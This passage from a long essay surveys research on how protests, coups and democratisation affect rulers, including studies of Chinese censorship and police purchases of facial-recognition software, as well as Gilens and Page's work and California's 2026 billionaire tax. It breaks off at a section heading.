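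Case studies like these can still miss concessions that kept a crowd from gathering at all. Bueno de Mesquita and Smith (2022), in *Institutional Change as a Response to Unrealized Threats*, tried to include them by using the leader's health, among other factors, to estimate how likely a revolution or a coup was, whether or not one took place. They then compared the two risks with changes in political institutions and found that leaders liberalised when the public was the greater danger and tightened control when their own associates were. The method assumes that a leader's health affects institutions only through these threats, but a sick ruler may also change the rules to secure the succession for his son.

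In *Democracy by Mistake* (2020), the political scientist Daniel Treisman doubts that most rulers who brought in democracy meant to do so. He notes that many rival theories assume rulers give up power on purpose, whether to prevent revolution, win a war or defeat a rival. He read the history of every transition since 1800 and rated how well each theory fitted. At least one theory of deliberate choice probably fitted in 24% to 36% of cases, depending on how he defined democratisation.

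Treisman concludes that in about two-thirds of the cases, rulers were trying to keep power and blundered. Argentina's generals invaded the Falkland Islands in 1982 and lost the war. Augusto Pinochet held a referendum on his own rule in Chile in 1988, expecting to win. Other rulers ignored protests until it was too late, or began small reforms that they could not control. This share may be too high, because a reasonable gamble that fails can look like a blunder in hindsight.

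Treisman's finding weakens the idea of a far-sighted elite more than it weakens the case for public pressure. When a ruler falls because he made the mistake of ignoring a crowd, the crowd still brought him down. But Treisman's cases, like Kuran's theory, undermine the hope that an elite will recognise the danger and concede in time.

### Whether democracy made incomes more equal

In *Democracy, Redistribution, and Inequality* (2015), Acemoglu, Robinson, Suresh Naidu and Pascual Restrepo tested the assumption that poor voters will tax the rich, using data from countries around the world between 1960 and 2010. They compared how taxes and inequality changed after countries became democratic with how they changed in countries whose political systems stayed the same. They also controlled for earlier levels of taxes and inequality, because a crisis that brought democracy might already have changed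 them.

Democracy raised tax revenue as a share of national income by about 16% in the long run, so a country that had collected 20% of national income would end up collecting around 23%. Secondary schooling also expanded, but the four economists found no consistent effect on income inequality.

The tax result is more reliable than the inequality result because governments count revenue every year, while many countries measure inequality only occasionally and change their methods between surveys, which can hide a real effect. Both results also depend on nothing else having changed at about the same time as the political system, but new democracies have often opened their markets or sold state companies within a few years of the first election.

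Acemoglu and his colleagues suggest several reasons why votes might not bring equality. One is that an elite that loses control of the law can make up for it by means such as lobbying, bribery or violence. After the American Civil War, Black men in the South gained the vote, but white landowners and their allies took it away in practice through terror, poll taxes and literacy tests.

Democracy can also open up well-paid work that the old regime had reserved for a few. Apartheid kept most skilled jobs in South Africa for white people. When it ended, many educated Black South Africans moved into the middle class while millions of others remained unemployed. Ending apartheid was just, but it left overall income inequality about as high as before, because inequality among Black South Africans grew as the gap between white and Black incomes narrowed.

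The middle class may also gain more from elections than the poor or the rich do, since parties compete for its votes. It may prefer that governments fund universities or pensions for salaried workers rather than give cash to the poor, and the rich may pay little of the cost. This would explain how taxes could rise without a fall in inequality.

An average near zero can also result from opposite changes that cancel out. Michael Dorsch and Paul Maarek argued in 2019 that democracy should not affect all autocracies alike, because they range from very unequal countries run by landowners to communist states with fairly equal pay. They found that inequality fell after democratisation in countries where it had been very high and rose where it had been low. Some of this could be an illusion, because unusually high or low readings tend to be followed by more ordinary ones even when nothing has changed.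 Dorsch and Maarek used several methods to guard against that.

If Dorsch and Maarek are right, the vote does reduce inequality in countries where wealth and power are most concentrated. However, most of the change they found was in income before taxes and benefits. This suggests that democracy reduced inequality mainly by improving access to jobs, schooling and better pay, which helps only people whose work someone will pay for.

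## When protests and uprisings succeed

Autocrats who lose power by force usually lose it to people who worked for them. Svolik, in *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule*, counted 316 authoritarian leaders who left office between 1946 and 2008 by some means other than natural death or a constitutional procedure such as an election. He could establish how 303 of them lost power. Members of the leader's circle, government or security forces removed 205, just over two-thirds. Popular uprisings removed 32, and another 30 stepped down under public pressure to democratise. Assassins killed 20, and foreign powers removed 16.

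Insiders also account for the largest share of removals in later counts, although definitions and totals vary. According to *Leadership Transitions and Survival*, a manuscript on coups, the Archigos database of national leaders lists about 145 irregular exits between 1945 and 2015, and more than half of them were coups. Another database lists 245 removals by coup between 1950 and 2024. When an autocratic regime falls, another autocracy often replaces it. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014) recorded every breakdown of an autocratic regime between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people, and only a minority led to democracy.

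Svolik's figures probably understate the influence of protest, because he counts any forced removal by an insider as a coup. In April 2019, Sudan's generals arrested President Omar al-Bashir after months of protest. Svolik's definition makes that a coup, while *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (Chenoweth 2020) treats it as a victory for a mass movement. Both descriptions fit, since the generals had kept Bashir in office for decades when protests were smaller.

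Insiders have several reasons to turn against a ruler when crowds appear. A large protest reveals discontent that people had hidden, and it forces commanders to decide whether to shoot. Officers who expect the ruler to fall would rather abandon him early than fall with him. By removing him themselves, they may also keep their posts and property.

A ruler can reasonably fear an uprising even if few succeed. If the chance of being overthrown by one were 1% a year, it would be about 18% over twenty years. The consequences can also be worse than those of a palace coup. Goemans (2008) points out in *Which Way Out?* that how a leader loses office affects what happens to him next. Nikita Khrushchev, whose colleagues removed him in 1964, retired on a pension. In December 1989 the Romanian dictator Nicolae Ceaușescu called a rally to condemn riots in another city, and the crowd of about 100,000 turned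 on him. He promised higher salaries, then ordered his forces to clear the streets. Protests spread, the army stopped firing on civilians, and soldiers shot him and his wife after a summary trial.

Uprisings may also be rare because rulers work hard to prevent them, by keeping food cheap or arresting organisers. But a ruler who expects his allies to depose him has reason to buy their loyalty first, so much of what he gives away may go to generals and party bosses. Svolik argues that few dictators can govern alone, and that only the threat of replacement stops them from taking their allies' share of power. The public matters more to a ruler who has eliminated every ally capable of removing him, as Muammar Gaddafi had in Libya before an uprising overthrew him in 2011 with help from NATO aircraft.

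### Counting campaigns

In *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011), the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan found that nonviolent campaigns succeeded 53% of the time and violent ones 26%. They compared 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006, all of which had at least 1,000 participants and tried to remove a government, expel an occupier or win independence for a territory. They classified each campaign as violent or nonviolent by its main method, and counted it as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak and was a cause of that outcome.

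Chenoweth later extended the data to 2019. Of the 628 campaigns on the new list, 565 had ended.

| Outcome, 1900–2019 | Nonviolent campaigns | Violent campaigns |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Success | 51% | 26% |
| Limited success | 16% | 12% |
| Failure | 33% | 61% |

These rates are weak evidence about protests with smaller aims, such as a tax on the rich, because the researchers left those protests out. The rates also do not measure what happened to wealth after a victory.

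The same research produced the "3.5% rule", the claim that no government has survived a challenge in which at least 3.5% of the population (about 12 million people in the United States) took part at its peak. *Questions, Answers, and Some Cautionary Updates Regarding the 3.5% Rule* (Chenoweth, 2024) describes the figure as a summary of past campaigns that does not guarantee future success. Bahrain's movement of 2011 to 2014 failed even though more than 6% of the population took part. Most successful nonviolent movements never reached 3.5%, although Harvard Kennedy School has described the rule as if most of them had.

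Large turnout also partly results from a movement's other strengths. Chenoweth notes that organisation, momentum and good leadership often come before a large turnout, and may matter as much. In a passage that the activist archive Commons Library reproduces, Chenoweth adds that a large crowd usually reflects much wider support among people who stay at home. A movement that brought 3.5% of the population into the streets while most of the country opposed it would be unlike the movements in the data.

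### Why fewer campaigns have succeeded since 2010

From the 1960s until about 2010, more than 40% of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, and in the 1990s the rate reached 65%. Since 2010, nonviolent campaigns have succeeded less than 34% of the time, and violent campaigns 8% of the time.

One explanation is that governments have learned to see peaceful crowds as a danger, and some now send agents into movements to divide them or provoke violence before they gain wide support. Another is that some surviving regimes, such as those in Iran and Belarus, may be unusually strong because they have already defeated several challenges. A third is that the United States has put less pressure on its allies to respect human rights. Chenoweth doubts that this pressure was ever as strong as the argument requires, since the US also helped to install several dictators.

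Chenoweth mostly blames changes in the movements. In the 1990s, the average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak, but after 2010 the figure was only 1.3%. Organisers have also come to rely on marches, which may leave factories and ministries working normally, and to neglect general strikes and mass disobedience, which do more to disrupt a government.

The two kinds of explanation are hard to separate because effective repression also makes crowds smaller. The mix of campaigns may also have changed. Activists started 96 nonviolent campaigns in the 2010s, compared with 60 in the previous decade. If phones let them gather large crowds without first spending years building an organisation, more weak campaigns would have started, lowering the success rate even if governments had become no better at repression.

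### Doubts about the numbers

Some critics dispute how campaigns were classified. Alexei Anisin, whose objections appear in the encyclopedia entry *3.5% rule*, argues that the original dataset omitted failed nonviolent uprisings and successful violent revolutions, which would make nonviolence look more effective. He also objects that it treated revolutions as peaceful even when people without guns threw stones or burned cars. Chenoweth and Christopher Wiley Shay have since added cases and corrected errors. The newer figures still show a gap between nonviolent and violent campaigns, but Anisin's point about unarmed violence makes it less clear what that gap measures.

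Cause and effect may also run the other way. People may join a protest because they can already see the regime weakening, in which case large protests would coincide with the fall of rulers even if the protests had no effect. Groups may also take up arms mainly where peaceful protest is hopeless, so violent campaigns may face harder opponents.

Chenoweth replies that nonviolent campaigns do better even after controlling for the type of regime, its repression and its military strength. Observers often call a regime weak only after it has fallen, and many had thought Bashir's government was secure. But the controls are coarse, and people in a capital may know that the army is wavering long before any dataset could show it.

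### Soldiers and business owners who change sides

Chenoweth attributes the success of nonviolent campaigns largely to defection. These campaigns tend to be larger than armed movements and draw on more parts of society, so soldiers and officials are more likely to know someone in the crowd. In Serbia in 2000, security forces refused orders to shoot at demonstrators. During the Sudanese uprising, unions and professional associations stopped cooperating with the government.

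A soldier who refuses orders alone risks prison or execution, but if his whole unit refuses with him, he may be hailed as a hero the same day. So, like a protester, he has to guess what the others will do. A crowd that includes his neighbours gives him a reason to refuse and to expect that other soldiers will too.

Such ties were weak in Bahrain. The ruling family is Sunni and most protesters were Shia, while the police included many Sunnis recruited abroad. Saudi Arabia also sent troops to support the government. In Syria in 2011, President Bashar al-Assad relied on units whose officers came disproportionately from his own Alawite minority, and these units fired on peaceful crowds. His army collapsed in December 2024, but that was during an armed rebel offensive after thirteen years of war.

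Wealthy people can defect too, as many white business owners in South Africa did when they publicly supported ending apartheid after strikes, boycotts and foreign sanctions. The African National Congress had long promised to nationalise the mines and banks, but it dropped the plan as it prepared to govern. Owners could then accept majority rule without expecting to lose their companies. A movement that needs defectors from the elite may therefore have to let them keep their wealth, which can limit what it does once in power.

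### Rain on the day of the rally

*Do Political Protests Matter?* (Madestam, Shoag and colleagues, 2013) used rain as a natural experiment to separate the effect of a crowd from the discontent behind it. On 15 April 2009, the day American tax returns were due, between 440,000 and 810,000 people attended the first large rallies of the Tea Party, a conservative movement opposed to the Obama administration's spending. The study compared counties where it rained that day with counties that had been equally likely to get rain but stayed dry.

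Dry weather on the day of the rallies had lasting effects. In the following year's congressional elections, the Republican share of the vote was about 1.6 percentage points higher in counties where the rallies had been dry. These counties also had more local organisers and larger rallies in 2010. Members of Congress responded before the election. Those from districts that had been dry that day cast roughly one extra conservative vote out of the 24 that a conservative group scored in 2010. Democratic members from these districts were also about nine percentage points more likely to retire.

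The researchers repeated the test with rainfall on other dates between 1980 and 2008, and none produced as large a combined effect. Existing political differences between rainy and dry places are therefore unlikely to explain the result. The researchers also estimated that each additional protester brought the Republicans about 12 votes, but that number is less reliable. Rain reduced newspaper coverage as well as attendance, so some of the votes may have come from publicity. Attendance figures were also poor, and if they missed half of the extra protesters in dry places, the true number would be closer to six votes.

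The rallies worked by recruiting people who then organised and voted, without anyone in Congress having to fear a revolution. But they did not push policy towards sharing wealth. In a survey shortly before the 2010 election, people in dry districts were almost six percentage points more likely to oppose higher taxes on incomes above $250,000, although this estimate is statistically weaker than most of the others. Wealthy people can also help to organise public pressure. Americans for Prosperity, one of the main Tea Party organisations, was founded by the billionaire brothers Charles and David Koch.

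### Protests and the value of political connections

*The Power of the Street* (Acemoglu, Hassan and Tahoun, 2017) measured how protests in Egypt during the Arab Spring affected the share prices of politically connected companies. The researchers studied 177 companies on the Egyptian stock exchange. They identified 22 as connected to President Hosni Mubarak's party because a director or major shareholder appeared on a list of prominent party members that activists had posted online. They linked another 33 to the army through state holding companies. They then compared the share prices of connected and unconnected companies, allowing for size, debt, industry and sensitivity to market movements.

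Over nine trading days around Mubarak's fall, shares of companies connected to his party fell about 13 percentage points relative to those of unconnected companies, a loss of $2.8 billion. The comparison matters because the whole market was falling at the time.

Protests also reduced the value of political connections when no government fell. Between January 2011 and July 2013, a crowd of 500,000 in Tahrir Square lowered the value of companies tied to whoever was then in power by about 0.8%, relative to unconnected companies. During the sixteen months of army rule after Mubarak, the protests together lowered the value of army-linked companies by about 4.7%. Complaints on Twitter helped predict protests but had no direct effect on share prices, so investors apparently cared whether people would go out into the street.

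When protests in Egypt hurt companies tied to the ruling faction, Acemoglu and colleagues found no matching gain for companies tied to rival factions. The rivals should have gained if the protests had merely moved favours from one faction to another. The researchers conclude that crowds limited how much any faction could take through monopolies, cheap state loans and similar privileges. Company accounts offer some support, since firms connected to Mubarak's party were unusually profitable before the uprising and lost that advantage afterwards. Still, most of the evidence concerns what investors expected, and Egypt's situation was unusual.

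The check lasted only as long as the protests. When they weakened, connected companies recovered some of their advantages, according to Chicago Booth's *How hashtags can push down stock prices*. Hassan explains there that once crowds turn out in support of a government, investors expect it to feel free to abuse its power again. After the army took power again in July 2013, it severely restricted protest and expanded its own businesses.

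The shares also lost value without changing hands. Ahmed Ezz, a steel magnate and senior figure in Mubarak's party, went to prison, and the government licensed new competitors to his factories. He later paid a settlement and kept his steel business. Protest in Egypt threatened the part of a fortune that depended on official favour. An AI company that owed its profits to a protected government contract would be similarly vulnerable, more so than one whose customers would buy its product under any government.

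### Nepal, Madagascar and Iran

In September 2025 Nepal's government blocked 26 social media platforms, including Facebook and YouTube. Young people were already angry about corruption and about politicians' children who displayed their wealth online. On 8 September police fired on demonstrators and killed 19. The next day crowds burned the parliament building, the main government complex and several politicians' homes, and Prime Minister K. P. Sharma Oli resigned. More than 70 people died in all.

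The 3.5% rule would have required about a million protesters, and there were far fewer. The killings turned a protest against a ban into a revolt against the government, and the army did not fight to keep Oli in office. It helped negotiate an interim government under a former chief justice, Sushila Karki, whose main task was to hold elections in March 2026. Nepal already had elections, so the protesters brought forward a change that voters could have made later. Rioters burned hotels and looted supermarkets, which destroyed some private wealth without redistributing ownership. The arson also illustrates Anisin's objection, since a researcher could defend labeling the uprising either violent or nonviolent.

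In Madagascar, protests over water and power cuts began later that month. President Andry Rajoelina dismissed his government, but the protesters wanted him to resign too. The United Nations counted at least 22 people killed, some by the security forces and others in violence and looting by gangs unconnected with the protesters. On 11 October soldiers from CAPSAT, an army unit that had helped bring Rajoelina to power in 2009, refused to shoot and joined the crowd. Rajoelina fled the country, and within a week the unit's colonel, Michael Randrianirina, was president.

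The defection decided the outcome and put the defectors in charge. Randrianirina promised elections within two years and chose a businessman as prime minister, which angered some of the young protesters. One large fortune came under threat. Mamy Ravatomanga, a wealthy ally of the fallen president, Rajoelina, fled to Mauritius, where the authorities arrested him in a money-laundering investigation. His arrest did not amount to a wider change in who owned the country's land and companies.

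The protests in Iran began among people with property, when shopkeepers in Tehran closed their shops in late December 2025 as the currency collapsed. Demonstrations spread across the country. The government replaced the head of the central bank and offered people a monthly credit worth about $7, but the protests continued, and many demonstrators called for an end to the Islamic Republic. On 8 January 2026 the authorities cut off the internet, and over the following days security forces killed large numbers of protesters. The government itself reported more than 3,000 deaths, and human rights groups counted many more.

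In Iran, no important part of the security forces changed sides, and the protests ended without a transfer of power or wealth. The Revolutionary Guards, who led much of the repression, also control large construction and energy companies, so their commanders had a financial reason, as well as orders, to defend the government. In Madagascar, by contrast, officers in the army unit CAPSAT could abandon the president and expect to gain from his fall.

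## How autocracies answer complaints and use surveillance

Shooting at crowds is risky for an autocrat because his soldiers may refuse. On most days he relies on officials who answer complaints, censors who delete posts and police who watch likely organisers. The most direct evidence on how this works comes from China, where researchers have tested parts of the system and measured the government's responsiveness, meaning how much its actions change with what people want or complain about.

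### A request for help, with and without a threat

An unemployed man wrote to his county government through its website to ask whether it could help him. His wife had also lost her job, his mother was ill and his son had school fees to pay. The neighbourhood committee had refused him Dibao, a cash benefit for households below a local income line.

For *Sources of Authoritarian Responsiveness*, Chen, Pan and Xu (2016) posted a request from a fictitious man to 2,103 Chinese counties to see which would answer. About a quarter of the counties received only the request. The others received it with one of three additions: that neighbours had the same problem and would work out what they could do together, that he would report the matter to higher officials, or that he was a long-standing and loyal member of the Communist Party. They assigned the four versions at random within each prefecture, the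 next level of government up, so differences in wealth or efficiency between counties should not explain the results.

| Version of the message | Counties that replied | Counties that replied publicly |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Request only | 32% | 21% |
| Hint of collective action | 42% | 32% |
| Threat to tell superiors | 40% | 26% |
| Claim of party loyalty | 36% | 25% |

Threatening collective action and threatening to complain to higher officials both raised the reply rate by more than chance would explain, but claiming loyalty did not. The hint of collective action was so mild that most people who commented on the design beforehand expected it to have no effect. It also made officials more likely to reply publicly. Chen and colleagues suggest that a public reply is the easiest way to reach other people with the same complaint, whereas an official threatened with a complaint to his superiors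 would rather settle the matter quietly.

The replies do not show that officials conceded anything. The applicant was fictional, so nobody could receive the benefit, and the researchers did not measure anything officials did beyond answering. Some replies only gave a telephone number or asked for more details. Even when the request hinted at collective action, 58% of the counties did not answer.

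Most of the increase came in replies that explained who qualified for the benefit and how to apply, which took more work than putting the man off. The hint barely changed the number of replies that put him off, often by asking for details such as his address. This gives little support to the idea that officials replied in order to find out who the troublemaker was.

The experiment also tested junior officials, not the people who rule China. Unrest counts against a county official when the party evaluates him, so he may fear his superiors more than the crowd. He may also want to avoid the trouble of a protest. The experiment cannot separate these motives. Moreover, the national leadership gives up almost nothing when an official explains a benefit that already exists.

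### What the censors deleted

*How Censorship in China Allows Government Criticism but Silences Collective Expression* (King, Pan and Roberts, 2013) examines posts collected from 1,382 Chinese websites in the first half of 2011, before censors reached them. The researchers collected about 3.7 million posts on 85 topics, from a popular video game to the dissident artist Ai Weiwei, and used software to check repeatedly whether each post was still online. They analysed a random sample of about 127,000. Censors had removed about 13% of posts overall, usually within a day.

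The censors deleted only somewhat more of the posts on topics the researchers had expected to be sensitive (24%) than of those on other topics (16% or 17%). To find out what the censors were looking for, King and colleagues identified 87 sudden surges in posting and the event behind each one. The share of posts deleted rose by an average of 27 percentage points during surges over events that involved a protest, a person who had organised protests before, or nationalist feeling of a kind that had brought crowds out in the past. It did not rise during surges over government policies or other news.

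They then compared posts that criticised the state with posts that supported it. For three events with the potential for collective action, including Ai's arrest and protests in Inner Mongolia, censors removed about 80% of both kinds. For three other subjects, including corruption and the one-child policy, they removed about 10% of both. One surviving post called a named city government shameless and said its officials all kept mistresses. But censors deleted a post that praised the state's compensation for people whose homes it demolished and condemned a man who had bombed government buildings.

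The censors removed almost anything about an event that might bring people together, including posts that made no call to action. Their rule was broader than a ban on calls to assemble, which is how people often summarise the finding. Sorting events is easier than judging the intention behind each post, and news of a protest can draw a crowd without an invitation.

Harvard Magazine's *Harvard team probes Chinese censorship of social media* reports that both this study and a later one, in which the team submitted its own posts, suggest that the government fears collective action. *Dilemma of Criticism*, an article on the causes of Chinese media censorship, cites scholars who argue instead that the party tends to ban news that directly threatens its legitimacy. The two accounts overlap, since a report on Ai's arrest could both prompt collective action and threaten the party's legitimacy.

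The data also miss people who kept quiet out of fear and posts that automatic filters blocked before they appeared. The harshest criticism may be over-represented in what is missing. The posts date from 2011, two years before China's highest court ruled that a defamatory post could bring up to three years in prison if 500 people shared it, which made criticism much riskier for anyone with a large audience.

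### Listening to govern better, or to prevent organisation

One explanation of these results is that rulers want to govern better. National leaders cannot easily tell which county officials are stealing or incompetent, and those officials have strong reasons to hide it. Public complaints help leaders check on them with little effort. They also reveal some of the hidden discontent that Kuran described. King and colleagues suggest that a government may learn what would satisfy people by tolerating criticism.

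The other explanation is that rulers listen in order to stop people from organising. They answer a complaint so that its author will not join with others, and they delete any discussion that might bring people together. Answering individuals can weaken collective action, the second of the five steps from discontent to lasting concessions.

The county experiment fits both explanations. A third of counties answered a polite request with no threat, as one would expect if officials cared about doing their jobs. Officials who received the message hinting at collective action also learned that other families had the same trouble, and a conscientious official might treat a widespread problem as more urgent. But the threat to tell superiors contained no such information and worked almost as well, so pressure probably explains at least part of the effect.

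The two aims conflict when a complaint is useful to the government but could also start a protest. In 2011, people in Jiangsu province posted online blaming battery factories for lead poisoning in children and complaining that hospitals would not release test results. A government trying to govern better would have wanted to know this. But villagers had already gathered at a factory to demand answers, and censors deleted many of the posts. Officials could still have read them first, so the government may have kept the information while denying it to everyone else.

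### What police bought after unrest

Police can also respond to unrest by buying better surveillance. Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023), in *AI-tocracy*, studied this using two sets of records. The first covered 9,267 episodes of local unrest in China between 2014 and 2020, taken from a database that extracts events from news reports. About a quarter were protests, and the rest were public demands or threats, such as a threat to boycott. The second came from nearly three million government contracts, which the researchers matched to 7,837 Chinese companies that make facial-recognition software. In one contract, a city police department in Heilongjiang ordered a system able to cover at least 30 million people.

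When unrest in a prefecture rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how much something varies), police purchases of facial recognition rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation in the next quarter. Purchases rose only slightly before the unrest, which suggests that police were mostly reacting to it rather than anticipating it.

A local slump might have caused both the unrest and the purchases, so Beraja and colleagues used weather as a natural experiment. A storm can keep people at home or make it harder to move police. The researchers started with 18 weather measures, such as thunder, rain and visibility, and used an algorithm to choose the combinations that best predicted unrest on days when there was also unrest elsewhere in China. Unrest that the weather helped to explain was followed by an even larger rise in purchases, of nearly 0.4 standard deviations. That figure is probably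 too high, because the method splits the data randomly, and when the researchers repeated it 100 times the median estimate was about 0.24.

It is harder to tell whether the software worked. Police buy the most where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison could make facial recognition look as if it caused unrest. The researchers instead studied weather that normally goes with unrest, and found that it had less effect where police had already bought more of the technology. An extra standard deviation of past purchases reduced this effect by about a quarter, and by at least half where police had bought cameras to go with the software. Cameras without the software made no difference.

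This is the study's most important result for public pressure, but also one of its less certain ones. In the basic comparison, the reduction of a quarter is significant only at the 10% level, though it meets the usual, stricter 5% level after controlling for population. Unlike the weather, the purchases were not random, so police who bought the software may also have recruited informants or made more arrests. Beraja and colleagues found no similar effect from facial recognition bought by hospitals, schools and other public bodies, which makes it less likely that well-run local governments just had both more technology and less unrest. Controlling for police hiring also hardly changed the estimated reduction.

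The news reports may also be a biased measure of unrest. If the places with the most surveillance also suppressed more news, unrest would appear to fall there even if it had not. Beraja and colleagues cite research finding that censors generally don't suppress reports of local unrest, and they obtained similar results for protests, demands and threats, even though these differ in sensitivity. But King and colleagues found that social media posts about local protests were among the most heavily censored. Censors may treat news articles and social media posts differently, so the two findings don't necessarily contradict each other, but the measure of unrest is less reliable than it seems from the number of recorded events.

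The purchases also helped the companies that sold the software. In the two years after its first police contract in a prefecture with recent unrest, a company released about ten more software products than it otherwise would have, an increase of nearly half. About five of those were for commercial customers. Police contracts can give a company money and access to large amounts of government data, which it can use to develop other products. These companies also became three to four percentage points more likely to start exporting than companies with other government contracts from places with similar unrest, a large difference given that only about 1% of companies with such police contracts exported.

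Beraja and colleagues conclude that autocracy and surveillance AI can strengthen each other. Unrest leads police to buy software, the sales pay for better software, and better software makes later unrest less likely. The public did affect what these governments did, but the governments responded by buying surveillance software. The researchers do not claim that AI is the main reason China is stable. Most of the software releases they counted were new products built on existing technology, not major inventions.

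### Protesters who adapt

Facial recognition is most useful against someone acting alone. In 2019 Nikolay Glukhin rode the Moscow metro with a life-size cardboard figure of a jailed protester. Police found pictures of him online and arrested him in the metro days later. The European Court of Human Rights ruled in 2023 that Russia had used facial recognition to arrest him and had violated his rights.

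Larger movements have found ways around surveillance. In Hong Kong in 2019, protesters wore masks, hid behind umbrellas and paid cash for train tickets so that their travel cards would not record their trips. Enormous crowds still came, and the government withdrew the extradition bill that had started the protests. These precautions did not protect people once the authorities were willing to prosecute on a large scale. After Beijing imposed a national security law in 2020, police arrested most of the opposition's leaders, who were already public figures and could be identified without cameras.

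In Iran, surveillance identified more offenders than the government could easily punish. A United Nations fact-finding mission reported in March 2025 that the authorities were using drones, facial recognition and a phone app to catch women who broke the headscarf law. Many women in Tehran still left their hair uncovered, and the government had already put a harsher law on hold. Surveillance also didn't prevent the protests that began in December 2025, and the government still needed security forces willing to shoot to end those protests.

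Nepal's ban on social media in September 2025 did not stop young people from communicating online. They used software that disguised their location, and after the prime minister lost power, they used the chat platform Discord to debate who should lead the interim government. Nepal had much weaker controls than China, so its experience is weak evidence of what a better-equipped police force could do.

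### Cheaper concessions and cheaper repression

Better information can lower the cost of both helping people and repressing them. Suppose a town has 1,000 discontented residents. A government that knows nothing about them might have to pay each one 10, or 10,000 in total. If it learns that only 200 are in serious need, it can help those 200 for 2,000. If it learns that only 20 could organise the others, it could detain those 20 at a cost of 100 each, also 2,000 in total. The same surveillance budget could pay for either kind of information, and a government can use both.

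*To Repress or to Co-opt?* (2021), by the political scientist Xu Xu (not the Xu of the county experiment), compares how Chinese counties changed as they acquired digital surveillance systems at different times. After acquiring them, counties spent more on public security, arrested more political activists and provided fewer public goods. Xu argues that a ruler who cannot identify his opponents has to keep everyone reasonably content, and can stop doing so once he knows whom to arrest. Counties may have cut services for other reasons at the same time, but the result is evidence against the hope that a better-informed autocrat will share more.

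China's government combined concessions with repression in late 2022. A fire in an apartment building in Ürümqi killed ten people, and many Chinese blamed the strict Covid controls for delaying their rescue. Crowds in several cities protested by holding up blank sheets of paper, which gave censors no words to delete. Police used phone data to trace people who had been at the protests, and detained some of them. Within two weeks the government had abandoned most of the controls, while some of the people who had demanded this were in detention. The virus was already spreading out of control and the economy was suffering, so the protests may only have brought the decision forward.

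## Wealth and majority opinion in democracies

In a democracy, people who want the rich to share more can elect politicians who promise to tax the rich, without having to frighten a ruler or hope that soldiers will change sides. In some American states they can also vote on the tax themselves, as voters in several states did in November 2026. Political scientists have studied how closely elected governments follow ordinary people's opinions.

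### Whose opinions become policy

The best-known study is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's "Testing Theories of American Politics" (2014). They collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking a national sample about a change in federal policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle and at the 90th percentile of the income distribution. They also scored how strongly 43 powerful interest groups, most of them representing business, favoured or opposed the change. Then they checked whether the government had made the change within four years.

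On its own, middle-income support predicted policy fairly well. But middle-income and affluent people tend to support the same proposals, so Gilens and Page used a regression, which estimates the influence of one factor while holding the others constant. Moving from the lowest to the highest level of affluent support raised the estimated chance of a policy change by 76 percentage points. The figure was 56 points for interest groups and 3 points for middle-income people, the latter too small to distinguish from zero.

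Gilens and Page's study became famous for finding that middle-income people had "near-zero" influence on policy. Once Gilens and Page knew what the affluent and the interest groups wanted, knowing what middle-income people wanted barely improved their predictions. Ordinary people still often got their way, because better-off people wanted the same things.

The affluent did not always win either. When four-fifths of them supported a change, the government made it only about 45% of the time, since American institutions make any new law hard to pass. These affluent people were also not very rich. Gilens and Page used people at the 90th income percentile, whose households made about $146,000 in 2012, as a stand-in for the wealthy because ordinary polls reach almost no millionaires.

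In "When Do the Rich Win?" (2017), Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalyzed the same data and found that majorities of the middle and the affluent took the same side on about 90% of the questions. On the remaining 185, the affluent got their preferred outcome 53% of the time and the middle 47%. Policies that only the poor supported passed about 19% of the time, roughly half the rate for policies that only the middle or only the affluent supported.

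Counting wins this way treats a narrow majority the same as an overwhelming one, and most of the 185 disagreements were narrow. Still, a 53–47 split is hard to reconcile with the idea that middle-income people have no influence.

In 2015, Omar Bashir raised a statistical objection to Gilens and Page's method. When two groups' opinions move together, a regression has few cases in which to separate their effects, and small measurement errors can lead it to attribute one group's influence to the other. Bashir created artificial data in which middle-income people did have influence, and found that the method tended to underestimate it by a wide margin. He also pointed out that Gilens and Page's full model explained only about 7% of the variation in what the government did.

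Peter Enns made a different argument the same year, that two income groups can support policies at different levels but still rank them in the same order. Suppose 70% of the affluent support policy A, 50% support B and 30% support C, while the figures for middle-income people are 60%, 40% and 20%. A government that enacts only the most popular proposal will choose A whichever group it listens to. Enns found that the groups' rankings were similar enough for policy to look much the same either way.

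Gilens replied that this is "democracy by coincidence", and that ordinary people cannot rely on it when their interests diverge from those of the rich. A tax on AI fortunes may be such a case. But the affluent people in Gilens and Page's data are at the 90th percentile of income, and people at that level mostly live on salaries. If AI cut the pay of lawyers and programmers, they might side with middle-income people against the owners of AI.

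Researchers have found that governments also respond unequally to rich and poor in Europe, where private donations matter less in elections. "Not Just Money" (2021), by Lea Elsässer, Svenja Hense and Armin Schäfer, found that German policy followed the opinions of better-off people more closely, and Wouter Schakel reported the same for the Netherlands. Limits on campaign money would therefore not be enough to make governments equally responsive. Poorer people vote less, and few legislators have ever done working-class jobs. "The Rich Have a Slight Edge" (2024), by Mikael Persson and Anders Sundell, compared a much larger set of countries and, as its title suggests, reached a more modest conclusion than many readers drew from Gilens and Page.

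### California's billionaire tax

A ballot measure lets voters decide on a policy without legislators. In 2026 a healthcare workers' union, SEIU-UHW, used one to propose a one-time tax of 5% on the wealth of every Californian worth more than $1 billion. The union wanted the money mainly to replace federal health spending that Congress had cut the year before. According to CBS News, the tax excluded real estate and some retirement assets, and supporters expected it to raise $100 billion over five years.

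The billionaire tax, Proposition 40, lost with about 52% against. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans new state taxes on financial assets, business interests and intellectual property. The Los Angeles Times' *Voters pass Proposition 42, barring new taxes on personal assets* (2026) explains that opponents of the billionaire tax had put Proposition 42 on the ballot as a "poison pill". If both measures had passed and Proposition 42 had received more votes, it would have cancelled the tax. Only another statewide vote can undo Proposition 42, so the union's campaign left billionaires' wealth better protected than before.

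The ban covers shares, which make up most of the large technology fortunes, but not real estate or income. Yu, Hwang and Kuang (2026), in *California billionaires faced down a tax and won new protections*, point out that it also constrains Democratic leaders who said they wanted the wealthy to pay more but disliked how the union had written its tax.

### The case that money decided it

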